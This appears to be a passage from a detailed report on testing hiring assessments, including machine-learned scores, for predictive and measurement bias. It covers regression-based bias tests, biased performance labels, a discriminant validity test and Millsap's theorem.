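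Even large studies can have low power. Rotundo and Sackett also compared the same 17,020 white workers with 1,212 African American workers and found correlations of 0.15 and 0.10, respectively. They found no slope bias, but Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the study had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of that size. To reach 80%, it would have needed about 90,000 white and 32,000 African American workers, as well as much more reliable ratings.

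This calculation does not show that the study missed a large bias. It starts from the difference that the study observed, and such calculations generally give low power when that difference was not significant. From the reported figures, the slopes were about 0.158 and 0.123, so the rating increase associated with each extra test point was only about 0.035 points smaller for African American workers.

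Aguinis and colleagues had already argued that small differences can affect many people. They estimated that using a common line in this comparison would wrongly reject about 250 of the 1,212 African American workers. In the comparison with 6,296 African American workers, however, the same method implied that the employer would wrongly hire about 1,134 of them. Both estimates count a decision as wrong if the group's own line would have reversed it at a cut-off near average performance. When a test predicts performance weakly, its line is nearly flat, so a slight shift up or down changes the decision for many people close to the cut-off. The large numbers therefore show how sensitive the decisions are, but not that these people would perform much better or worse than predicted.

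Random error in test scores can create a false difference in intercepts between groups. When one group has a lower average score, this error can make the test appear to overpredict that group's performance, even if true scores predict performance identically in both groups. Aguinis and colleagues calculated how often this would happen with a reliability of 0.8 and a gap of one standard deviation between the groups' averages. A significance test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about 12% of the time with 250 people and 46% of the time with 1,500. The rate rises with sample size because a larger sample makes the same small distortion easier to detect.

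But an employer sees only observed scores, not true ones. If people in group 2 perform worse on average than people in group 1 with the same observed score, the common line still overpredicts group 2's performance, although the argument changes the explanation for the overprediction.

### From significance to size

Mattern and Patterson's study was one response to this challenge. Aguinis and two co-authors reanalysed its data in 2016 and found that predictive bias varied between colleges by more than sample size, range restriction and other artefacts could explain. On this view, the average bias across colleges is a poor guide to the bias at any one college.

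Other researchers responded by measuring how large the bias is instead of only testing whether it is significant. One such measure is dMod, which gives the average difference between the groups' predictions in standard deviations of performance. Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, a review of 328 papers on algorithmic bias, give a simple approximation of it:

overprediction of group 2 ≈ performance gap − (correlation × score gap)

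Suppose group 1 scores 0.76 standard deviations higher than group 2 on average, and the correlation between scores and performance in group 1 is 0.3. Group 1's regression line then predicts that group 2's average performance will be 0.76 × 0.3 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations lower than group 1's. If it is actually 0.35 lower, the line overpredicts group 2's performance by 0.12. If it is only 0.10 lower, the line underpredicts it by 0.13. Fairly small changes in the performance gap can therefore reverse the direction of the bias.

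Something like this happened in research on Hispanic workers. In 2020, Berry and colleagues combined averages for the three quantities from different sets of studies and concluded that cognitive tests underpredicted Hispanic workers' job performance by 0.21 standard deviations. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and Berry's *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* used 119 studies that provided all three quantities for the same people. It found that the tests overpredicted performance by between 0.04 and 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the correction for statistical artefacts.

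Taking the three quantities from the same studies is a clear improvement because it avoids combining a score gap from one kind of job with a performance gap from another. But the result still depends on range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and Berry did not correct the score gap for it because about 83% of their studies tested current employees and they found no sign of restriction in the data. Oh and colleagues objected that current employees have also been selected, so some restriction is almost certain. Sackett and colleagues replied that most studies lack the applicant data needed to correct for it. Even the direction of the average bias for Hispanic workers therefore remains in dispute.

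The direction of predictive bias is more consistent for Black test takers. In *On the assessment of predictive bias in selection systems*, Dahlke and Sackett (2022) applied effect-size measures to combinations of predictors and found that the familiar patterns by race and ethnicity held across samples. They concluded that the bias was small and usually consisted of overpredicting the performance of underrepresented groups.

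Aguinis and Culpepper objected that Dahlke and Sackett had presented their index as a complement to significance tests but then used it as the main measure. They reanalysed the College Board data with a statistic that balances how well an equation fits against how many coefficients it has. An equation with different intercepts and slopes for the two groups scored best on this statistic in all 247 comparisons of Black and white students and all 264 comparisons of Latino and white students. Each comparison covered one college's intake for one year.

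This unanimous result is surprising because the comparisons included only about 120 Black students on average. With so few, chance could have favoured a simpler equation in some colleges even if the slopes really differed. A better fit also does not show how large the common line's errors are or whom they affect. An employer deciding whether to use a score needs that information more than it needs to know which equation fits best.

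### When a relevant predictor is missing

Employers seldom base hiring decisions on a single test, yet researchers often analyse tests one at a time. A test analysed alone may look biased because the analysis leaves out another quality that affects performance and on which the groups differ. Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003) examined this omitted-variables problem in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, using data from Project A, a large US Army research project on selecting soldiers.

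The technicians' quiz ignored patience, which had a weight of 0.5 in performance and was 0.4 higher in group 2 at every level of knowledge. If the analyst enters only the quiz score and the subgroup, the equation is

Performance = 0.5 × knowledge + 0.2G

where 0.2 is 0.5 × 0.4. If the analyst adds a good measure of patience, its coefficient becomes 0.5 and the coefficient of G falls to zero. If group 2 were instead less patient by 0.4, the quiz alone would overpredict its performance, and the coefficient of G would be −0.2.

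Suppose the company already measures patience in an interview and hires on the average of the quiz and interview scores. Its decisions then have no predictive bias, although a study of the quiz alone would find some. A combined score can also be biased when the test alone is not, for example if group 2 scores lower on the interview for reasons unrelated to performance. Only an analysis of the combined score would show how well the company predicts each group's performance. Dahlke and Sackett recommend this analysis for compensatory systems, where a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another.

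The quiz measures knowledge accurately, so if the company hires on it alone, the deficiency is in the battery of assessments as a whole rather than in the quiz. Replacing the quiz with another knowledge test would not help, but adding a measure of patience would.

The order of the assessments also matters. If the company uses the quiz to decide whom to interview, the quiz is the only predictor in that first decision, and patient applicants with low quiz scores never reach an interview that could make up for its errors. Employers use many AI assessments at this stage, including the pymetrics games.

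Measuring the missing quality only for research does not remove the bias either. An analyst could give current employees a patience questionnaire, add the results to the equation and find that the subgroup coefficient disappears. This would explain why the quiz underpredicts group 2, but the company would still reject the same applicants until it used applicants' patience scores in its hiring decisions.

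Some missing variables describe the workplace rather than the applicants, such as the mentoring and retention programmes for underrepresented groups that Aguinis and Culpepper mention. If a company starts mentoring only new employees from group 2, and this raises their performance by 0.2 at every score, group 1's line will underpredict their performance by 0.2, even though the test had no predictive bias before the programme. Predictive bias therefore depends on the workplace as well as the score, so a study at one employer may not apply to another.

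The omitted-variable argument can also become an excuse, because almost any bias could be due to some unmeasured quality. A vendor that offers this defence should therefore name the quality, measure it and show that including it in the model shrinks the subgroup coefficient. The College Board's data on women's grades would be a natural place to look for such a quality, for example how steadily students work, but it too would have to be measured before it counted as evidence.

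### Testing an AI score as one predictor

An AI assessment may combine thousands of features. SIOP's 2023 supplement on AI-based assessments advises analysts to treat the final score as the single predictor in the Cleary regression. This is sensible because the employer acts on the score, not on the separate features. Testing each feature alone would also recreate the omitted-variables problem, since every analysis would leave out all the other features.

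However, the result doesn't show what happens inside the model. Errors from different features can cancel out, as they did when the technicians' software gave long answers higher scores, and the regression then shows no bias. The errors may no longer cancel out after the vendor retrains the model, so the employer would have to repeat the test.

It is hard to know how to fix an algorithm that fails a test for predictive bias. If a battery of four hiring tests underpredicts a group's performance, an analyst can examine each test and look for what is missing. When a model uses thousands of features, the same result does not show whether the developer should remove features, add features or collect different training data.

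The choice of test data also matters. A model trained to reproduce performance ratings will tend to fit the people it learned from, including any subgroup whose membership it can infer from the features. Its errors for that subgroup may therefore be close to zero in the training data but not among later applicants. According to Hickman and colleagues, the most rigorous check uses a sample collected after training, because this resembles how the employer will use the model. They also warn that the relationships it learned can change after deployment, for instance when applicants start writing their answers with language models. For older scoring keys based on applicants' backgrounds, researchers recommended rechecking every two to three years.

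Comparing a model's accuracy across subgroups can miss predictive bias, so it cannot replace the regression. Hickman and colleagues treat equal accuracy and the absence of predictive bias as equivalent when the model's label is the work outcome itself. That holds only if the accuracy measure accounts for the direction of errors. For example, a model that overpredicts everyone in group 1 by 0.2 and underpredicts everyone in group 2 by 0.2 has the bias that Cleary described, even though its average absolute error is the same in both groups.

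### How little evidence there is for AI scores

Published tests of predictive bias in machine-learned hiring scores are extremely rare. Hickman and colleagues found that research on algorithmic bias puts little emphasis on it. They advised organisations to monitor deployed models for it and noted that studies of such monitoring had not yet addressed predictive bias.

*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025), a more recent review, gives the same impression. It covers nearly 20 studies published since 2016. Several compared machine scores with later outcomes, including turnover among schoolteachers and supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance employees. The correlations were about 0.20 before statistical corrections, similar to those for cognitive tests. Almost all the studies also checked for differences between subgroups'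 scores. The review's summary of the main findings includes both kinds of result, but no test of whether a common regression line predicts performance equally well for each subgroup.

Campion concludes that machine learning can meet the basic principles of personnel selection and describes it as "incapable of subjectivity and bias". The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Neither a correlation of 0.20 across all employees nor equal average scores rules out a common regression line that underpredicts one subgroup's performance. The overall conclusions of the six studies by Koenig and colleagues don't rule this out either.

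*Theory-Driven Game-Based Assessment of General Cognitive Ability* (Landers, Armstrong and colleagues, 2022), the closest published test, examined whether scores from games designed to measure cognitive ability predicted students' grades differently by race and gender, and found no difference. This is encouraging for game-based testing, but it provides little evidence about a system like pymetrics, because grades are not job performance and the researchers designed the games around a single named ability instead of training a model to find whatever predicted an outcome.

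The shortage is partly due to the amount of data the test needs. Suppose an employer has hired 300 people with the help of an AI score, 60 of them from group 2, and group 2's line is 0.2 standard deviations higher than group 1's, which is about as large as the biases at issue in the dispute over Hispanic workers. If the score correlates 0.3 with performance, the usual test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Finding no significant bias in such a study would be weak evidence that there was none.

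A vendor could get a larger sample by combining records from many clients, which works best if the clients use the same model and measure performance in the same way. Pymetrics trained each client's model on that client's own employees, so pooled records would mix scores from different models. Underprediction of a subgroup's performance at one employer could then offset overprediction at another.

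## When the outcome used for training is itself biased

Cleary's regression assumes that the record of people's performance is correct, but that record can be deficient or contaminated, just as a test score can. Developers may train a model on a biased record and then use the same record to check the model.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments in April 2019. Eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose which outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay, and the choice often depends on which records the client has. The fact that human recruiters also rely on subjective reviews and on the example of past employees, as vendors point out, does not make those records more accurate as training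 data.

### What each outcome leaves out and lets in

A supervisor's rating leaves out work that the supervisor never sees, such as a technician's patience on unmonitored calls. It also reflects the supervisor's feelings about the employee. *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation* (Lefkowitz and Battista, 1995) found that supervisors' liking for employees was very strongly associated with the ratings they gave, whatever the employees' ability. Many companies also show managers each employee's self-evaluation before the managers decide on a rating. Harvard Kennedy School warns that managers may lean towards the employee's own rating. A group whose members rate themselves modestly could then get lower ratings for the same work.

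Sales figures leave out whether customers were satisfied and whether the salesperson helped colleagues, even though they look more objective. They also depend on the salesperson's territory, which can lead to what psychologists call opportunity bias, where some groups get better chances to succeed than others. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, give the example of police departments that assigned Black and white officers to areas with different crime rates, which would affect their arrest counts.

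Customers' prejudices can also affect earnings. In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied an online platform that replaced its five-star customer ratings with a thumbs up or down. They report in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* that racial gaps in ratings and income were no longer visible after the change. A model trained on the earlier income data would have learned from a figure that looked objective but partly reflected the rating scale.

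Retention doesn't measure how well people worked, so someone who did a mediocre job for three years counts as a success and an excellent employee who left after ten months counts as a failure. It also depends on childcare problems, long commutes, harassment and layoffs. The choice of outcome can reverse which group looks better. McKay and McDaniel found that Black employees received lower performance ratings than white employees on average, but that employers dismissed them less often. The finding on dismissals comes from only six samples with 1,336 people in total.

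The label pymetrics used, whether someone was a current employee, does not measure performance. It also reflects everything that influenced who applied, who was hired and who stayed.

Past hiring decisions have a similar fault, because they record what recruiters thought of applicants before any of them had done the job. The best-known example is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, which marked down applicants from women's colleges (Coston, 2026, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*). St George's, a British medical school, had earlier trained an admissions algorithm on its own past decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities.

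A label can be biased even if nobody has made a prejudiced judgement about an individual. In a well-known health care study from 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that used patients' medical costs as a proxy for their need for care. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, which it could do even while predicting costs accurately.

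### People who were never hired

Employers have job performance records only for the people they hired. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups have identical résumés, and half of each group would do the job well. A manager interviews them all and can partly tell who is good, but holds group 2 to a higher standard. The manager hires 40 of the 50 good applicants and 20 of the other 50 from group 1, but only 20 of the good applicants and 5 of the others from group 2.

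| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants hired | 60% | 25% |
| Hired people who do well | 67% | 80% |
| Rejected people who would have done well | 25% | 40% |

The groups are equally good, but a developer would not see that in the records. Group 1 looks much better if the developer uses hiring decisions as the label, while group 2 looks better if the label is the performance of the people hired, because its members had to meet a higher standard to be hired.

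The same gap in the records distorts testing. If the model uses only the résumés, it predicts a 71% chance of success for everyone, which is the overall success rate of the 85 people hired. Among those people, the prediction is 4 percentage points too high for group 1 and 9 points too low for group 2, so an analyst would report a bias against group 2. But among all the applicants, it is 21 points too high for both groups, because the 71% applies only to people whom the manager also approved. If the company replaces the interview with the model, the success rate of the people it hires will fall to about 50%.

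Coston describes a similar gap in court records, which do not show whether defendants who stayed in jail would have reoffended. She recommends estimating the missing outcomes. One way is to assume that rejected people would have performed like hired people with the same records. In the example above, this would give rejected members of group 1 a success rate of 67%, when the real figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because the manager learned things in the interview that the records do not contain. An employer can avoid the assumption by hiring a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but few employers would want to pay for that.

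### How much of the gap in ratings is bias?

If supervisors underrate a group, the gap between that group and others should be larger on supervisors' ratings than on more objective measures. McKay and McDaniel's review, the largest at the time, combined 572 comparisons of Black and white employees, covering about 110,000 people. White employees scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average. The gap was 0.28 on supervisors' ratings and 0.22 on objective measures, which suggests that rater bias explains little of the overall gap.

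However, ratings contain more random error than objective measures do, and random error makes a gap measured in standard deviations look smaller. McKay and McDaniel corrected for this by assuming a reliability of 0.6 for ratings and 0.8 for objective measures, with lower values for single-question measures. The gaps became 0.40 and 0.27, so the difference roughly doubled. The assumption about ratings seems reasonable, since *An updated meta-analysis of the interrater reliability* later found a reliability of 0.65 across 132 samples.

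The comparison also depends on which aspects of performance each method covers.

| Measure of performance | White average minus Black average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Job knowledge tests | 0.53 |
| Work samples (simulated job tasks) | 0.42 |
| Overall performance | 0.35 |
| Core job tasks | 0.21 |
| Helping colleagues and other extra effort | 0.13 |
| Absence and lateness | 0.09 |
| Personality and social skills | 0.07 |

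McKay and McDaniel found larger gaps on the kinds of measures that correlated more strongly with cognitive tests. The average gap across objective measures will therefore be large if many of them are knowledge tests and small if many are attendance records, regardless of what raters do.

Earlier reviews that compared ratings with objective measures had conflicting results. McKay and McDaniel cite a 2002 review by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw in which the gap was 0.30 on ratings and 0.12 on objective measures. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found similar or somewhat larger gaps on objective measures. For job knowledge, for example, the gap was 0.55 on objective tests and 0.15 on ratings.

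The fairest way to compare ratings with objective measures is to use both for the same employees. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance* (Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, 1986) found 53 samples that allowed this. The overall racial gaps were almost identical, at 0.20 for ratings and 0.21 for objective measures, but the results varied with the aspect of performance measured. For output and complaints, the gap was larger in ratings (0.22 against 0.16), while for training and job knowledge it was smaller in ratings (0.23 against 0.34). A model trained on ratings of output might therefore inherit a bias that the overall average does not reveal.

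*A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that white raters gave white employees higher ratings, by 0.37 standard deviations, and Black raters gave Black employees higher ratings, by 0.45. In real workplaces, the effect was more likely where Black employees were a small part of the workforce. *Rater-ratee race effects in performance ratings of managers* (Mount, Hazucha and colleagues, 1995) found that Black raters and white supervisors rated members of their own race higher, but white peers did not. These results are hard to explain without some bias, though they don't show which raters were more accurate.

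Studies including Rotundo and Sackett's *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction* (1999) had encouraged psychologists to think that racial bias in ratings was not a serious problem. In *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* (2005), Stauffer and Buckley re-examined the data behind the belief that ratings are free of such bias. They called the belief mistaken and concluded that ratings may well contain a racial bias large enough to matter in practice.

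Mracek (2011), in *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, compared ratings with walk-through tests of job performance and reached the opposite conclusion, that supervisors from the majority group had rated minority employees too generously. This conclusion assumes that the tests measured performance accurately. Work samples tend to show larger racial gaps than ratings of core tasks, so some of the apparent generosity could come from parts of the job that the tests left out.

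Ratings may also follow performance more closely for one group than for another. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, which combined 25 studies, found that ratings correlated more strongly with measures of work performance for Black employees than for white employees. This suggests the same rating can mean different things for the two groups, but it does not show whether either group's average rating is too low.

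Newer data have not settled whether gaps in ratings reflect bias. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal studied performance reviews at a company in 2025 and found that managers rated people of colour, and particularly Black people in the United States, lower than white people. One of the researchers said in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Why self appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), that they could not prove bias because they had no objective performance data. Most employers that train a model on appraisals also lack such data, so they should not assume that their ratings are unbiased, or that the whole gap between groups is bias.

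### Two biases that hide each other

Even a small bias in ratings can change the result of a test for predictive bias. In the earlier contamination example, two groups perform equally well, but poor recordings lower group 2's average interview score by 0.2. Within each group, performance rises by 0.862 for each point of the score. The lines that predict true performance are therefore

Group 1: performance = 0.862 × score

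Group 2: performance = 0.862 × (score + 0.2) = 0.172 + 0.862 × score

With accurate performance records, the Cleary regression finds the difference of 0.172 between the lines and shows that the score underpredicts group 2's performance. Now suppose that supervisors rate everyone in group 2 too low by 0.172. Group 2's line becomes

rating = 0.172 + 0.862 × score − 0.172 = 0.862 × score

This is exactly group 1's line, so the test finds no predictive bias, however large the sample.

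When the ratings were accurate, the common line underpredicted group 2's average performance by about 0.09. With the biased ratings, the common line is the same as group 1's, so it underpredicts group 2's average true performance by the full 0.172. Group 1's predictions are now correct on average.

Other amounts of rater bias lead to different wrong results. If supervisors instead take 0.3 off group 2's ratings, group 2's line falls 0.128 below group 1's, and the test indicates that the score overpredicts group 2's performance. If the interview software has no bias and supervisors take off 0.172, the test also indicates overprediction, and the employer may blame an accurate score for its supervisors' bias.

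Rater bias matters for research on conventional tests, which usually found that the tests overpredicted Black employees' performance. McKay and McDaniel report a gap of 0.35 in overall performance and cite a gap of 0.90 on cognitive tests among employees. If test scores correlate 0.3 with performance, the approximate formula for overprediction gives 0.35 − (0.3 × 0.90) = 0.08. But if rater bias accounts for 0.10 of the performance gap, the result is −0.02, a slight underprediction. The gaps come from different sets of studies, so this is not an estimate of the real bias, but it shows that a small amount of rater bias could reverse the usual finding.

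Rotundo and Sackett tested whether biased ratings were hiding a bias in cognitive tests. They compared Black and white employees twice, first using ratings from white supervisors only, then using ratings from supervisors of each employee's own race. If white supervisors' bias had been hiding underprediction of Black employees' performance, the underprediction should have appeared in the second comparison. Neither comparison showed predictive bias against Black employees. This is useful evidence against a large hidden bias, but it depends on same-race ratings being fair. If supervisors favour their own race, as Kraiger and Ford found, some ratings in the second comparison may have been too high.

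Researchers sometimes use the regression to look for bias in the performance ratings instead of the test. *Differential Prediction* (2008), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends this use. An analyst will attribute a difference between the regression lines to the test or to the raters, depending on which they trust less. The thesis adds that the method is useful only if the equation includes the rater's race as well as the employee's, which gives the analyst information that neither the scores nor the ratings contain. Output records or a supervised work sample could also provide such information, as long as they don't share the raters' bias.

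### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

In January 2026, Coston proposed a way to check whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as applicants' sex. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. For example, a depression questionnaire has poor discriminant validity if it predicts anxiety as well as it predicts depression.

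The analyst first chooses one or more permissible outcomes, such as appraisals or sales, and an impermissible one. A model can predict sex to some extent without being invalid, because sex may be correlated with performance. The test therefore only asks which outcome the model predicts better. With one permissible outcome, the hypothesis that it tries to reject is

H₀: average loss for the impermissible outcome ≤ average loss for the permissible outcome

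Loss measures prediction error. The method handles outcomes with two values, such as a good or a poor appraisal, and tests a finished model without retraining it.

The next step is to convert the model's score into a separate probability for each outcome by fitting a logistic regression on data set aside for this. Suppose a male applicant's score corresponds to a 70% chance of a good appraisal and a 55% chance of being male, and he later gets a good appraisal. One common loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is 0.36 for the appraisal and 0.60 for sex, so the model predicted the appraisal better by 0.24.

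The analyst calculates this difference for everyone in a fresh sample and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those favouring the appraisal outweigh the rest. The model passes if they clearly do. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

When there are several permissible outcomes, the analyst ranks each person's losses from smallest to largest. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the impermissible outcome should have an average rank of 2.5 if the model predicts all four equally well. To see whether a higher average could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles each person's losses and recalculates the average rank. Holm's procedure corrects for testing several models or impermissible outcomes by setting stricter thresholds.

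Coston tested the method on law school data, using a model that predicted whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three outcomes for 46% of people and better than all three for only 2%. It failed for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed for race. Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, against arrest within two years. COMPAS clearly failed for being under 25 and narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

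The failure for race in the law school data is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A model with no information about individuals could give each person a 93% chance of being white and have an average loss of about 0.25. Grades split evenly around the median, so its best prediction for grades would be 50%, with a loss of 0.69. Its loss would therefore be 0.44 lower for race than for grades. The difference for Coston's model was 0.50, so most of it could come from these proportions.

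Coston's calibration step is meant to prevent such effects, but a further test on family income suggests that it does not. Only about 8% of applicants were in the top income category, and the model could barely distinguish them from the others, with an AUC of 0.54. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person in a group than to a random person outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Yet the model failed the test for income too. The AUC for race was 0.89, which is a much better reason than the failed test to worry that the model's scores reflect race.

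Many hiring models would run into this problem. In a company where 90% of employees are men and half of all appraisals are good, predicting a 90% chance of being male for every employee would give a loss of 0.33. A score that correlated 0.3 with appraisals would only reduce the loss for appraisals from 0.69 to about 0.65, so the model would fail the comparison even if its scores were unrelated to sex. It would be fairer to compare how much the model improves on a constant prediction for each outcome.

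The version for several outcomes can also pass a model too easily. Suppose that, for every employee, a model predicts sex better than sales but worse than appraisals and retention. Sex then has an average rank of 3, which is above 2.5, so the model passes. But it should fail under Coston's definition, which requires a valid model to predict every permissible outcome better than the impermissible one.

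The method also does not correct a biased label, so a model that closely reproduces supervisors' unfairly low ratings of women can still pass. Coston acknowledges that a model can pass while predicting a poor substitute for the intended outcome, and recommends using the test alongside other evidence of validity.

When a model fails, Coston advises first collecting more data and then reconsidering the outcome it was trained on, rather than adjusting the model until it passes. For example, an employer might find that a model trained on work samples passes but one trained on appraisals fails. Coston did not try the method on hiring data, so nobody yet knows how often real hiring models would pass.

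## Why a score can pass one test of bias and fail the other

Even when performance records are accurate, a score can have measurement bias or predictive bias without the other. According to Borsboom and colleagues, many psychologists in the 1980s and 1990s seem to have assumed that measurement invariance and equal regression lines were nearly the same property. But in 1997 the psychologist Roger Millsap proved that the two are usually incompatible when subgroups differ in the construct being measured.

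### Millsap's theorem

*A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors in Testing* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010) sets out the assumptions that a single construct underlies both the score and the performance measure, and that both rise linearly with it. The intercepts, slopes and error variances must also be the same in every subgroup, which is called strict measurement invariance. This applies to the performance measure too, so supervisors must rate equally good employees alike, whatever their subgroup.

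Under these assumptions, the lines that predict performance from the score have equal slopes only if the construct has the same variance in each subgroup. When it does, the subgroup with the higher average on the construct also has the higher line. The lines therefore coincide only if the subgroups have the same mean and variance on the construct.

Borsboom and colleagues set aside the remaining exceptions as "esoteric". One is a score with no random error, which no hiring assessment achieves. Another is a construct that is unrelated to performance, in which case both lines are flat and the score is useless to the employer.

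### The simplest case

Suppose that the score X and performance Y each equal the construct θ plus independent error:

X = θ + e

Y = θ + d

The errors average zero and have the same variance in every group, so there is no measurement bias. Within each group, θ is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation 1.

An employer knows X and has to work back to θ. Within a group, the slope of the line that predicts θ from X is Cov(θ, X)/Var(X). Because the error is independent of θ, this equals Var(θ)/Var(X), which is the score's reliability, r. The line passes through the group's averages, and both of these are m, so

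expected θ at score X = m + r(X − m) = rX + (1 − r)m

Since d averages zero at every score, this is also the expected performance. The slope is the same in every group, but the intercept, (1 − r)m, depends on the group's mean.

If r is 0.8 and the means are 0 for group 1 and −0.5 for group 2, the lines are 0.8X and 0.8X − 0.10. An applicant from group 1 who scores 1 is 1 point above the group's average, and on average a fifth of that distance, 0.2, is luck. An applicant from group 2 with the same score is 1.5 points above the group's average, so the expected luck is 0.3. Subtracting the expected luck from the score gives an expected performance of 0.8 for the first applicant and 0.7 for the second.

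If the groups are the same size, the common line overpredicts group 2's performance by about 0.05 on average and underpredicts group 1's by the same amount. The statistician Howard Wainer named the effect Kelley's paradox, after a 1927 formula by T. L. Kelley for estimating ability from test scores.

The gap between the lines grows as the score becomes less reliable. It is 0.20 at a reliability of 0.6 and 0.025 at 0.95. It is smaller when performance also depends on many other things. If the groups do not differ on those, and performance is measured in standard deviations, group 1's line overpredicts group 2's average performance by

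score gap × correlation × (1/r − 1)

In the 119 studies of Hispanic workers described earlier, the score gap was 0.76 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives 0.76 × 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. Estimates of the overprediction in those studies range from 0.04 to 0.20, so unreliable scores could explain anywhere from less than a third of it to all of it.

Unequal variances produce different slopes instead. If the variance of θ is 1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, and the error variance is 0.25 in both, the slopes are 0.80 and 0.67. An analyst would report predictive bias even if the groups had the same mean.

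### A biased score with equal regression lines

Now suppose the software takes b points off the score of everyone in group 2, perhaps because of an accent. Group 2's line becomes 0.8(X + b) − 0.10, and group 1's stays at 0.8X.

| Points taken off group 2's scores | Group 2's line compared with group 1's | Result of the Cleary regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 lower | Overprediction of group 2 |
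| 0.05 | 0.06 lower | Overprediction of group 2 |
| 0.125 | The same | No predictive bias |
| 0.30 | 0.14 higher | Underprediction of group 2 |

A penalty of 0.125 points on the lower-scoring group makes the two groups' regression lines identical. A developer could therefore make a fair measure pass the Cleary regression test by adding questions biased against that group, as Borsboom and colleagues point out.

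With a penalty of 0.05 points, the common line still overpredicts the performance of the people whose scores are too low. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) state the general point in the title of their article, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*. Cognitive tests usually overpredict the performance of lower-scoring groups slightly. An unbiased but unreliable test would produce this result, but so could a test with a small bias against those groups.

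Underprediction of the lower-scoring group is more informative, because under Millsap's assumptions no unbiased score produces it. Either the score is biased or one of the other assumptions is wrong. For example, supervisors might overrate the group, or its members might have some other quality that helps them do the job.

Similarly, equal regression lines do not prove that a score is biased. If people in group 2 were more patient, and this raised their performance by 0.10 at every level of θ, the lines would coincide without any bias in the score. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, wrote that a test with equal regressions "must have measurement bias" if the groups' means differ on the construct. This claim is too strong outside the single-factor model, particularly for scores like those from pymetrics, which combine several traits.

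### Checking both properties on the same data

Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which the groups' regression lines can differ without measurement bias in either the test or the performance measure. One check uses two regressions, predicting performance from the score and the score from performance. If the single-factor model holds and the construct varies equally within the groups, the group with the higher average must have the higher line in both regressions.

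Olivera Aguilar describes a sample of 12,424 people in which the group with the higher averages had the higher line in both regressions, as the model requires. In another sample, of 68,766 people, the group with the higher averages had the higher line in the first regression but the lower line in the second. The model did not fit this second sample, so unreliable scores alone could not account for the difference between the lines.

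The formal version of the check uses factor analysis, and it works badly with one score and one performance measure. In Olivera Aguilar's simulations, it rejected the model that assumes no bias only about 5% of the time, even with samples of 20,000 and a bias of 1.19 standard deviations. This was no more often than when there was no bias. The model could fit the biased data by giving the score a negative error variance, which is impossible. She suggests treating a negative estimate as a warning of measurement bias in samples of 500 or more. Adding a second predictor also made the check better at detecting bias.

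Millsap complained in 2007 that studies of prediction hardly ever examined measurement in the same data. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined both in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, using College Board records from 176 colleges. They treated high-school grades and the three SAT sections as indicators of one common factor. They rejected measurement invariance for the mathematics section in 74.5% of cohorts when comparing Black and white students, and in 29.9% when comparing Hispanic and white students. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than white students with the same level of the common factor.

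Earlier work on the same records found that the common line overpredicted Black students' grades. A test can thus appear both to understate a group's ability and to overpredict its later performance, as in the second row of the table. Culpepper and colleagues also found that nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences were no longer significant once they allowed for measurement error in the predictors.

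Both results depend on the model, which assumes that at least one indicator works the same way in every group. A bias in that indicator would look like a bias in the others. The model also treats mathematics as a sign of general ability. If one group had been taught less mathematics, its members could score lower than their general ability suggests on a test that measured their mathematics correctly. A difference that loses statistical significance may still exist, because allowing for measurement error usually makes estimates less precise.

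### Error rates at a cut-off

Measurement invariance gives equally able people the same chance of passing, but it does not give groups the same error rates. Borsboom and colleagues define selection invariance as equality between groups in four proportions: the proportion of suitable applicants who pass, of unsuitable applicants who fail, of passing applicants who are suitable, and of failing applicants who are unsuitable. They proved that a test without measurement bias cannot make all four equal when the groups' distributions on the construct differ.

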